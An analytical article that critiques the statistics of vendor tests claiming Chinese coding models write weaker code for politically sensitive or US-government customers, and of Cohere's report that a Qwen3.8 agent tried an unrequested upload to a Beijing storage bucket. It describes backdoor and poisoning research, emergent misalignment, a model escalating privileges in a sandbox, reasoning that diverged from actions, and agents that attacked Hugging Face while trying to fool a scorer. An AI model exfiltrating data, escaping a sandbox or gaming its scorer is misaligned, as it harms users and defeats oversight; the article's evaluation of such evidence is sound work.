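The number of programs also affects how precise the results are. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the company ran 3,389 experiments but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, or seven or eight for each of the 27 customer descriptions if they were spread evenly. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times. If Qwen3-Coder wrote 15 programs for each of the two customers, with an average of 1 flaw per program for one and 2.3 for the other, the interval for the increase would run from about 25% to more than 300%. Qwen3-Coder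 may well have done much worse for the agency, but nobody outside Booz Allen can tell by how much.

### Could chance explain them?

Taken alone, CrowdStrike's Tibet result is statistically significant by the conventional 5% threshold. The model gave 68 flawed answers out of 250 when the prompt mentioned Tibet, against 47 or 48 for the plain prompt. If mentioning Tibet made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03).

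But CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the plain one. At the 5% threshold, chance would make about six of them look significant, three worse than the baseline and three better. These false results would also tend to occur together, because all the comparisons share a baseline. If the plain prompt happened to do a little too well, many of the other versions would look bad at once. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. To pass it, the Tibet version would have needed a rate of about 33%.

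The words "up to" also suggest that the Tibet result was at or near the top of the range. The highest of many noisy results is usually too high, because luck helped put it there. Suppose no phrase had any effect and all 120 versions had a true rate of 19%. With 250 independent answers per version, the highest observed rate would typically be about 25.6%, and it would reach 27.2% about one time in nine. So if the Tibet cue has a real effect, it is probably smaller than 8 points.

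The 250 answers are also not 250 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only 50 tasks. The gap amounts to about 20 answers. Four tasks that went from always safe to always flawed, five runs each, would produce all of it. In that case, the evidence that the cue harms coding in general would be four tasks changing in the same direction. Four coins all land the same way up 12.5% of the time:

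2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%

If the 20 answers were instead spread over many tasks, the evidence would be stronger than the simple test suggests, because each task serves as its own comparison. CrowdStrike's article gives no results by task, so the answers could be distributed either way.

The list of phrases raises a further question. It has 25 kinds of customer and nine political or geographical phrases, counting "none" in each case, which allows 225 combinations. CrowdStrike tested 121. If it had dropped the other 104 after seeing some results, the published ones would mean very little. There is probably an innocent explanation, though. Thirteen of the customers are particular organisations, including CrowdStrike itself, and it makes little sense to say that a well-known American company is based in Tibet. If CrowdStrike used those 13 on their own and combined the other 12 with all nine phrases,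 the number comes out exactly right:

(12 × 9) + 13 = 121

If so, CrowdStrike has much better evidence than its headline figure. Each political phrase would appear in 12 versions, giving 3,000 answers, and the same 12 kinds of customer without a political phrase would give another 3,000 for comparison. With samples that large, the interval is only about 2 points either way, so even a 3-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Pooling all the prompts about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong would make it possible to detect even smaller differences. The prompts to pool would need to be chosen for a reason other than their results, such as being about subjects China censors. Pooling would not add new tasks, so the result would still apply most directly to these 50.

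CrowdStrike may have done something like this. It states that several phrases changed the rate significantly and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. False positives due to chance would be spread across all the phrases, including those about pharmaceutical companies, so a cluster on subjects that China censors would be good evidence of a real effect. The article doesn't include the figures needed to show such a cluster.

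Booz Allen's staff explained in a webinar published with *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that when their system finds a hint of an effect, it adds runs beyond the original plan to make sure that the finding is statistically significant. Repeatedly adding runs and checking the result makes a false alarm more likely. A tester who checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Booz Allen could have avoided this by treating the first runs as a hint and counting only the new ones, but it doesn't explain in the appendix whether it did.

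Hirundo made fewer comparisons, but it still had some choice of which to highlight. Four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow 12 comparisons, not counting any with the security instruction. The three headline gaps are between the US and Chinese contractors, between the Hong Kong group and the neutral customer, and between the US contractor and the neutral customer when the instruction is included. By the same simple test as before, each has a p-value of about 2% or 3%. Correcting for just these three comparisons would lower the threshold to 1.7%, and none of the three would pass.

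*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* reports that Hirundo had tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap. The gap is therefore probably larger than it would be on an average task, but if all the apps in the main test were new, this choice doesn't exaggerate the gap for the chosen task.

### Who counts the flaws?

CrowdStrike's AI judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check it, a human scored 85 randomly chosen answers. In 91% of them (about 77), the judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable. Because the sample was so small, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

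An error rate of 9% looks alarming beside a gap of 8 points. But errors that are equally common for every customer make a gap look smaller. If a judge catches 90% of flawed programs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, then:

measured gap = (0.9 − 0.1) × true gap

A true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.

The greater danger is that the judge makes different errors for different customers. The judge is also a language model with its own associations, and words such as "Tibet" or "Uyghur" can easily end up in a program's comments or page titles. Around 81% of R1's answers to the plain prompt counted as sound. If such a word made the judge wrongly flag an extra 10% of sound programs, the measured rate of insecure code would rise by about 8 points with no change in the code. The human check cannot rule this out because it included only 85 scores, fewer than one for each of the 121 versions.

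The checked answers may not have been typical of R1 either. CrowdStrike also reports an F1 score of 0.89, which combines the share of flawed programs that the judge flagged with the share of flagged programs that were flawed. Together with the previous figure, this score implies that the human found at least 36% of the 85 answers vulnerable, nearly twice R1's baseline rate. The sample probably included answers from weaker models that CrowdStrike also tested.

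Both problems are easy to fix. Before grading the code, a tester can replace any names in it that hint at the prompt. The tester can also ask people to grade a few hundred answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

Booz Allen combined scanners that look for known weaknesses, searches for suspicious patterns, and review by a language model. It told Fox News that its analysts also checked code by hand. Using several methods is better than relying on one, but the appendix doesn't show how often they agreed. According to the appendix, standard scanners missed many of the flaws. If so, the language model or the analysts presumably found them.

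Hirundo's method is the most convincing of the three. It counts an app as hackable only if an attack breaks into it, which leaves little room for a grader's bias. Its weakness is that only apps that run can be attacked. BaxBench's own leaderboard includes only apps that pass all its functional tests. Luria explains that this rule would have excluded most of what such a small model writes, so Hirundo attacked every app that ran. If the model built more working apps for the US contractor than for the Chinese one, more of the US contractor's apps could be hackable even if their code was no less secure. The number of running apps for each customer would show whether this happened.

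### Are these the right comparisons?

In CrowdStrike's best-known comparison, one prompt names no customer and the other mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet. R1 may write worse code for industrial control systems wherever they are. Comparing the second prompt with one that places the same system in the United States, or in no particular place, would better isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet. CrowdStrike's list of phrases includes both alternatives, but the article doesn't give the rate of insecure code for either.

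The list also includes "run by the Islamic State", which most developers would consider sensitive for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. If that phrase worsened the code as much as "run by Uyghurs", R1 would seem to react to anything controversial. CrowdStrike doesn't report that result either. It did compare one politically sensitive request with a harmless one. When CrowdStrike asked R1 for a web app with several politically sensitive cues about Uyghurs, the model left out any real login protection, so anyone could open the page for managing users. R1 also stored passwords insecurely in 35% of attempts. When CrowdStrike repeated the experiment with a football fan club's website, the code still had flaws, but much milder ones. The contrast is vivid, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of attempts or the fan club's rates.

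Booz Allen's 27 customer descriptions include several useful controls, such as a restaurant, a hobby photographer and especially a Chinese central government agency. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote more flaws into code for the Chinese agency, the trigger would be government work in general, perhaps because the model attempts more elaborate code for such customers. The published results don't include this comparison.

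The vendor tests include one American model, Claude, whose vulnerability score fell by 18% when the customer was a US agency, so this prompt does not make every model's code worse. This doesn't show that nationality explains the difference between Claude and Qwen3-Coder, because they also differ in maker, training and price. If a model's origin made no difference, the one American model among the five would still have the best result one time in five. If the tests had included two more American models, and all three had done better than every Chinese model, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 35.

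The Chinese models also differed widely. Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%, MiniMax by 20%, DeepSeek by 5% and Kimi not at all. Booz Allen's statement that three of the four got worse therefore depends on counting DeepSeek's 5% change, for which it gives no margin of error. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score overall, lower than Claude's. The problem seems to lie more with Qwen3-Coder than with Chinese models as a group.

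It is also unclear whether Qwen3-Coder's weights are the cause. Booz Allen's report lists online services and locally hosted copies among the ways the team accessed the models, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. If so, the providers' instructions or filters may have affected the results, which cannot have happened in CrowdStrike's and Hirundo's tests.

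Another objection is that the prompts are unrealistic. Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that a real government employee would be unlikely to tell the model that they worked for an agency such as the FBI. Booz Allen answered in its webinar that developers, especially at start-ups, often mention who their software is for. The AI researcher Lennart Heim added that coding agents read whole projects, where a licence notice may name a government agency. But Heim thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice".

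### Refusals are easier to establish

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Refusals are easy to recognise, and the gap is far too wide to be sampling error. On 250 answers, the margin of error would be about 6 points.

Before R1 answered that it could not help, its written reasoning sometimes included a remark that Falun Gong was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical problem and a detailed plan, often with pieces of code. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". No outside filter was running, so the refusal must come from the weights.

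Booz Allen found that all four Chinese models refused some US government tasks that touched on subjects sensitive in China. The refusal rates were 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi and 8% for DeepSeek, compared with 2% for Claude. As a good control, Booz Allen also made the same kind of request about Russia. For example, it asked for one tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, and another to detect the Russian group Cozy Bear. Booz Allen writes in its appendix that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one in all cases, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 8% rate. The rates themselves still suggest that political subjects affect whether a model refuses, at least for the three models that refused often.

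These refusals make it harder to measure code quality, because a refused request produces no code to grade. If R1 refuses some tasks for Falun Gong more often than others, the code it does write comes from a different mix of tasks than the code for the plain prompt, and some tasks are easier to get wrong. A fair comparison would weight the tasks equally. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it treated refusals in its vulnerability rates. The problem is bigger for Booz Allen, which scored fewer than a third of its runs and gives refusals as the reason.

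### What Hirundo's retraining can prove

Unlike the other vendors, Hirundo tried to remove the cause. It gave Qwen3-Coder extra training meant to make the model forget its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, a process the company calls "Westernization". On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the share of answers that it judged censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. When the retrained model built the same apps for the same customers, the three headline gaps were no longer statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, it produced working apps about as often as before.

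Luria concludes that this proves the vulnerability is in the weights. Hirundo hardly needed the retraining to show that, since it had already run the model itself and changed only the customer. The experiment has two gaps of its own as evidence for the more interesting claim, that party alignment causes the weaker code.

One is that a gap can stop being significant without shrinking by much. To show that retraining helped, Hirundo has to compare the gap before with the gap afterwards, and both are uncertain. Suppose that the difference between the US and Chinese contractors fell from 11 points to exactly zero. With 190 apps per customer from each model, the 95% interval for the improvement would be:

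11 ± 14 points

This range includes zero, so even a perfect result would not establish that the retraining had changed anything. If the original gap was partly luck, it would probably shrink somewhat without retraining. Building another 190 apps per customer with the unmodified model would show by how much.

The other problem is that any further training changes the weights, whatever its subject, and this alone might remove a small difference between customers. Hirundo therefore needs a comparison model that has gone through the same amount of training, by the same method, on something irrelevant, such as opinions about cooking. If the difference survives the cooking training but disappears after the political training, party alignment becomes a much better explanation. If it disappears after both, the political content probably wasn't responsible. Several comparison models would be better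 than one, because the results of training vary partly by chance.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* also mentions a result that doesn't fit Luria's account well. The retrained model still showed one significant gap between the US defence contractor and the neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the effect moving from the country to the type of organisation. But the model may already have treated defence work differently from a fan club's website before the retraining, for reasons unrelated to the party.

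Hirundo states in an appendix to its study that the tests cannot show whether anyone put the gap into the model deliberately.

### Has anyone repeated the tests?

No independent group appears to have reproduced any of the three results. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* found no outside replication of Hirundo's test by 1 November 2026, and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team. Four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not respond when Fox News asked about Booz Allen's findings.

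Booz Allen reused the kind of prompt CrowdStrike had published, including a PayPal payment program and a financial institution based in Tibet. But it did not replicate CrowdStrike's test, because it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro instead of R1 and published no separate vulnerability rates for Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

Hirundo's test is the closest thing to a check on Booz Allen's. Both found that Qwen3-Coder did worse for an American customer with government ties. Booz Allen's 130% and Hirundo's 19% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Booz Allen's score can keep rising as a program accumulates flaws, whereas Hirundo counted the share of apps that an attacker could break into, and a share that starts at 59% cannot rise by 130%. The agreement in direction is some evidence that the effect is real in Qwen3-Coder, but it is weakened by Hirundo having chosen its task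 because it showed a gap.

Luria goes further and describes the two earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors. But Booz Allen wrote that it had seen no model insert a backdoor and had no proof that the flaws were intentional, and CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code.

CrowdStrike reported a partial replication. It tested one of R1's smaller distilled models, based on Llama, and found much the same biases, often in a more extreme form. This is puzzling because Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in those models. If both results are right, a model can learn to write weaker code without learning the censorship. The smaller model also takes far less computing power to run than R1, so it is a good starting point for an independent group. The group could choose a few hundred new tasks, fix the comparisons in advance, and run each task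 with "based in Tibet", "based in Peru" and no place named.

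## What does one attempted upload to a Beijing server show?

The tests of insecure code compared averages over hundreds of programs. A widely reported claim that a Chinese model contacts foreign servers without being asked began with a single command. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published by the Canadian AI company Cohere on 26 October 2026, describes how one of Alibaba's newest Qwen models tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing.

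The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose weights Alibaba had released in August. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reports more than three million downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Many organisations run such models on their own servers because they expect their data to stay there.

### What happened in the sandbox

Cohere was running the model as an agent, so it could issue commands to a computer as well as write text. The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark based on the work of security analysts. Cohere asked it for a rule to detect a common attack, in which someone downloads a malicious script into a temporary folder and runs it.

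Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) follows the trace, a log of what the model wrote and did. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that it should reply with a short acknowledgement and use no tools. In the same turn, it listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and read the network settings. Then it tried to upload a short test string to a bucket (a named storage area) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. The command was also set to return the server's response code, which would have shown whether the upload worked.

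The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no internet access. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was left over from training or was a deliberate way to call home. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) separates four questions: whether the model started an upload that nobody had asked for (initiation), where the upload was going (destination), whether anything arrived (transmission) and whether anyone wanted this to happen (intent).

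### Did the model start the upload unasked?

Critics called the evidence thin. Cornelißen notes that Cohere released only one trace, which stops before the result of the upload command. Some critics also suspected that Cohere had steered the model by supplying the start of a command. Cohere replied that it had done this only in later experiments, not in the original attempt. After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released the trace, the model's raw output and a script for reproducing the later experiments.

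Other critics accepted the trace but thought the upload was part of the job. Franzen (2026) quotes several of them in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*. An engineer argued that the model had followed its instructions, since the task was about a file-transfer tool. A professional writer of detection rules said that running a harmless version of an attack is a normal way to get a baseline before testing a rule.

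This could explain why the model checked which tools were available, but it explains the upload less well. The rule was supposed to detect a download followed by script execution, and Franzen points out that an upload to an outside bucket is neither. An analyst who wanted realistic logs would have downloaded a harmless script and run it.

So the model very probably did start an upload that nobody had requested. A single trace is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often.

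### How often does it happen?

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests. It estimates that even at that rate, agents taking a combined 10 million turns a week might make up to 100 attempts a week.

Suppose that the probability of an attempt is p on each call, and that calls are independent. The chance of seeing at least one attempt in n calls is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

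For a behaviour that occurs exactly once in 100,000 calls on average, this gives:

| Calls | Chance of seeing at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

Someone who tries the model a thousand times and sees nothing unusual has therefore learned very little about Cohere's claim. The same arithmetic gives a quick way to interpret a clean result. If a tester sees no attempts in n calls, the highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is about:

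3/n

A thousand clean calls rule out rates above about 0.3%, which is still 300 times the rate Cohere reported. The approximation fails for a single call, but the exact formula gives a limit of 95%, so Cohere's one normal re-run is compatible with almost any rate.

Cohere's own rate is also uncertain if it rests on very few attempts. If Cohere saw one attempt in exactly 100,000 calls, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. At those rates, a service with 10 million turns a week would average between about 3 and 560 attempts a week.

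The rate may also be much higher on certain tasks than it is on average. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 calls involved writing rules about malicious downloads, and the attempts occurred only there. The overall rate would still be 1 in 100,000, but the rate on those tasks would be 1 in 500. Even then, a re-run would look normal 99.8% of the time. This is fairly easy to test, because at a rate of 1 in 500, repeating the original task 1,500 times would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. If all 1,500 runs were clean, the rate on this task would probably be below 1 in 500.

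A comparison with other models would cost much more. When Cohere published its report, it gave no equivalent results for its own models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama or other Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Franzen rightly concludes that the report does not establish whether Qwen behaves differently from its competitors. But suppose that a tester gives Qwen and one other model the same number of calls. If their true rates are equal, each attempt is as likely to come from one as from the other, so the chance that six attempts all come from the same model is:

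2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%

Five attempts would give 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold. The tester would therefore need about six attempts by Qwen and none by the other model. If Qwen makes one attempt per 100,000 calls, that would take about 600,000 calls to each model.

### Where would the uploads go?

Because the behaviour is so rare, Cohere used a shortcut called prefilling. It gave the model the start of its own recorded output, including an unfinished command, and had it write the rest hundreds of times. Check Point, a security company, later did something similar. These experiments produce plenty of data, but they skip the rarest step:

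chance of an upload to a given address = chance that an upload starts × chance that a started upload goes there

An experiment that begins inside an upload command measures only the last term. Suppose one model starts an unrequested upload once in 100,000 calls and another once in 1,000, and both send a quarter of those uploads to Alibaba Cloud. The experiment would give the same result for both models, although the second is 100 times more likely to make an unrequested upload to Alibaba Cloud.

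Constantin reports that in 23% to 36% of Cohere's completions, the model tried to access an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to grab the keys, though its sandbox contained none. If a model did this on a real cloud server, it could expose the keys to the owner's data. But the address has no connection with China, since servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft use it too.

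In another experiment, Cohere added a save-to-disk option for downloads to the unfinished command. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host (a named server) on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common watchlisted host was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that fetches files on a user's behalf.

The second increase looks dramatic, but most of it follows from the first. A command to save a download is incomplete without an address, so the model naturally supplied one far more often. Assuming that each watchlisted host appeared in a web address, the share of addresses on the watchlist was:

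before: 0.5/4 = about 13%

after: 23/92 = 25%

So the share doubled, although the raw figures differ by a factor of 46. Even the doubling is uncertain, because 0.5% of, say, 400 completions is only two. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) also treats the jump to 92% as a sign of how strongly the setup can steer the model.

Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) appeared on 29 October. According to Wes, Check Point cut the recorded command off after the test string, just before the destination, and had the model complete it 64 times. The completions contained 52 distinct hosts, some of which looked local or were invalid. With that many different hosts, no single one can have appeared more than 13 times, or in 20% of the completions:

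64 − 51 = 13

If someone had trained the model to send data to one fixed collection point, the original address should have kept appearing. The result is good evidence against such a simple backdoor, at least one that works in the recorded situation.

It is weaker evidence against a preference for Alibaba. The name of a cloud storage host usually begins with the name of the bucket, so two invented buckets at the same company count as two hosts. In principle, dozens of the 52 hosts could belong to Alibaba Cloud. Counting the hosts by company would show whether the model favours its maker's service, and doing the same for other models would show whether that is unusual.

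Check Point also resumed the recording from an earlier point, where the model was checking which download tools it had. Swapping the names of two tools in that check changed how often the model went on to write a network command. A planted instruction would probably not depend on such a trivial detail, although even deliberate training can have clumsy results.

The two companies' figures are easy to confuse:

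| Figure | Whose | Where the model took over | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 call in 100,000 | Cohere | At the start of a task | How often an attempt occurs |
| 23% to 36% | Cohere | During a command | How often it reaches for the address that holds cloud keys |
| 4% and 92%; 0.5% and 23% | Cohere | During a command, before and after the added option | How often it writes any web address, or a watchlisted host |
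| 64 addresses, including some at Amazon and Microsoft | Apparently Cohere | Shortly before the address | Which destinations it writes |
| 52 hosts in 64 completions | Check Point | After the test string, before the address | How varied the destinations are |

Cornelißen described 64 generated addresses on 27 October, two days before Check Point published, so they presumably came from the material that Cohere released. Check Point presents its replays, also 64, as its own work. It may have used the same number of completions as Cohere, or the two sets may overlap. Until one of the companies clarifies this, it would be unwise to add the two sets together or to treat one as independent confirmation of the other.

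The recorded attempt was aimed at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, but the replays give no sign of one fixed target. An Alibaba Cloud address also does not identify who would have received the data, because customers rent storage there as they do from Amazon.

### Would anything have arrived?

The request did not reach the foreign server in the test. Cohere argued that on a developer's laptop with a normal connection, it would have reached the server before anyone noticed.

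The upload would have carried very little data. Franzen points out that the command contained only the test string, not the list of files or the network settings that the model had just read. The destination bucket may not have existed either. On the day Cohere published, an X user posted an error message indicating that it did not, and Franzen sent a request to the same address and got the same response.

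The bucket was missing when checked, as one would expect if the model had made up the name. But the check came after the test, so an owner could have deleted the bucket in between. Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled it during the test.

Even an unused name carries some risk. The request could still reach Alibaba's infrastructure, and Le Recul warns that someone else could claim the address. That person might then receive whatever a model later sent there, even if Alibaba had nothing to do with the original command.

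The evidence so far does not show that anyone's data was transferred. Le Recul adds that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, investigated separately and found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously call home or try to extract sensitive data. That is reassuring, but as the arithmetic above shows, even a large search can miss a very rare event.

### Does the case show intent?

The order of the commands is the most suspicious part, but on its own it is weak evidence of what anyone at Alibaba wanted. An intruder might look around a machine, check which tools are available and test an upload with harmless data before sending anything valuable. But a model working on a task about malware also has plenty of reason to reproduce the steps of an attack.

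The headline of Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) suggests concealment. The model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools, and a monitor that read only this reasoning would have let the upload through. But the same reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. According to Le Recul, Cohere sees this fault in about 1% of Qwen3.8's first responses and has not been able to link it to the upload. In April 2025 Anthropic found that the reasoning these kinds of models write often leaves out what influences their answers. A model's reasoning can therefore differ from its actions without any plan to deceive, and the upload command was visible in the log.

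In a separate offline test that involved no foreign server, Cohere's sandbox blocked the model from creating a temporary disk, and the model tried to give itself administrator rights. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said models sometimes get "really creative" when they try to break out of a sandbox, and that Cohere had seen its own models pick up strange habits in training. Many of the critics also thought a training habit was the most likely explanation.

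If the original prompt had contained the trigger for a planted backdoor, and the trigger worked almost every time, the re-run should have set the backdoor off. But one normal re-run cannot rule out a trigger that works half the time, let alone one that works once in a thousand. Thousands of re-runs would give stronger evidence against such triggers, but could not rule out one that appears only in other prompts.

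Zhang told The Register that Cohere has no evidence to conclude that the act was deliberate. Bot Mutiny, citing a TechCrunch report, says a sceptic who reviewed the released material found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

Unlike outsiders, Alibaba could search its training data for the bucket's name and check whether the bucket ever existed and, if so, who rented it. Reuters contacted the company outside business hours and could not immediately reach it, and Le Recul reported on 31 October that The Register and VentureBeat had received no response either. A few days of silence is weak evidence, since a company might say nothing whether it was guilty, innocent or still investigating.

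Even if someone at Alibaba had planted the behaviour, that would not show that the Chinese government had ordered it. The published trace contains no evidence either way about a government order.

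## Which other explanations fit, and which tests tell them apart?

At least six explanations could account for weaker code for Tibetans or an upload that nobody requested. Someone may have planted a backdoor. The behaviour may be a compliance side effect, a habit the model picked up in training exercises, or a reaction to any unusual wording. Text from outside the company may have caused it. The apparent effect may also be due to faulty measurement or chance. Only a planted backdoor and deliberate poisoning of the training text require someone to have wanted the behaviour. Several of the six explanations can be true of the same model.

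### A planted backdoor

Researchers have planted backdoors in models many times. In 2024 Anthropic showed that several kinds of later safety training failed to remove them (Microsoft, 2026).

Planting a backdoor takes little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

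These backdoors only made the models write gibberish, which is much simpler than writing plausible code with a hidden flaw. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. DeepSeek-R1 also has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Still, any developer that wanted to plant a backdoor could very probably do so, and that ability is little evidence that a particular model has one.

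The size of CrowdStrike's effect is more informative. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a working backdoor as one that the trigger sets off nearly every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stays the same. R1's rate of severe flaws rose only from 19% to 27.2%. Suppose that a backdoor caused the whole rise, and that it spoiled any sound program whenever it fired. It would then have fired in this share of cases:

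(27.2 − 19) / (100 − 19) = about 10%

A backdoor trigger that fails nine times out of ten is of little use to an attacker, particularly one who can't tell which programs contain the flaw. But a saboteur who cared most about avoiding detection might accept such a weak effect, so the low rate is evidence against a backdoor but doesn't rule it out.

A backdoor meant for use should also produce much the same flaw each time, because somebody has to find and exploit that flaw. CrowdStrike could check this by sorting the extra flaws by type. A random mixture of ordinary mistakes would make a backdoor less likely.

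Even a confirmed backdoor would not show who planted it. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get post-training data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

### A compliance side effect

CrowdStrike suggested that its result might be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning a model, which means giving a finished model extra training on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for a program and received insecure code without a warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the examples.

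In the original study, researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, training on wrong advice about subjects such as car maintenance had a similar effect to training on insecure code, while correct advice on the same subjects did not.

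In these experiments, bad code or bad advice led to bad behaviour on other subjects. For CrowdStrike's suggestion to hold, a political subject would have to set off bad code. Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, comes closer. Of these recipes, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was on a road trip. A subject that went with one kind of bad behaviour in training had become a trigger for another kind, and the rate was low, as in CrowdStrike's test.

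One objection is that commercial developers also train their models on vast numbers of good examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after 10,000 harmless examples, their models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data, although they passed the standard tests. They also produced this hidden misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 by mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations.

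The evidence on political training doesn't cover code. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. This suggests that political training on one topic can shift a model's opinions on others without making it worse at technical work. However, the maths problems contained no political cue, so they don't show what would happen if one were present.

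No published experiment appears to have trained a model to censor political subjects and then measured the security of its code with and without a political cue. Censorship training could plausibly affect code security, because some of the censored answers that Pan and Xu collected were false, and training on false advice can cause emergent misalignment. But nobody has shown that training on party slogans has the same effect as training on bad advice about cars.

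If R1's weaker code is a side effect of compliance, R1 should also give Uyghur customers worse recipes and tax advice, and it should do worst on the subjects it censors most. A backdoor for insecure code would affect only code. CrowdStrike found weaker code in the smaller, Llama-based version of R1, which censors almost nothing, and this is evidence against the compliance explanation.

### Habits from practice environments

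Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a practice environment, such as a simulated computer, and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes whatever the model did before a high score more likely. This can reinforce cheating, or a pointless routine that happened to accompany success, and the model may later repeat it where it makes no sense. For example, if Alibaba's practice tasks often involved copying files to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen might occasionally begin such a command during an unrelated task.

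In the summer of 2026, several American companies disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The largest incident happened at OpenAI during ExploitGym, a test in which models try to break into software through a known weakness. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards.

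OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them then found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

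Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player must find hidden information on another machine, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that its AI-assisted search had missed. When a company searches its logs for rare behaviour and reports that it found none, its search may have missed cases too.

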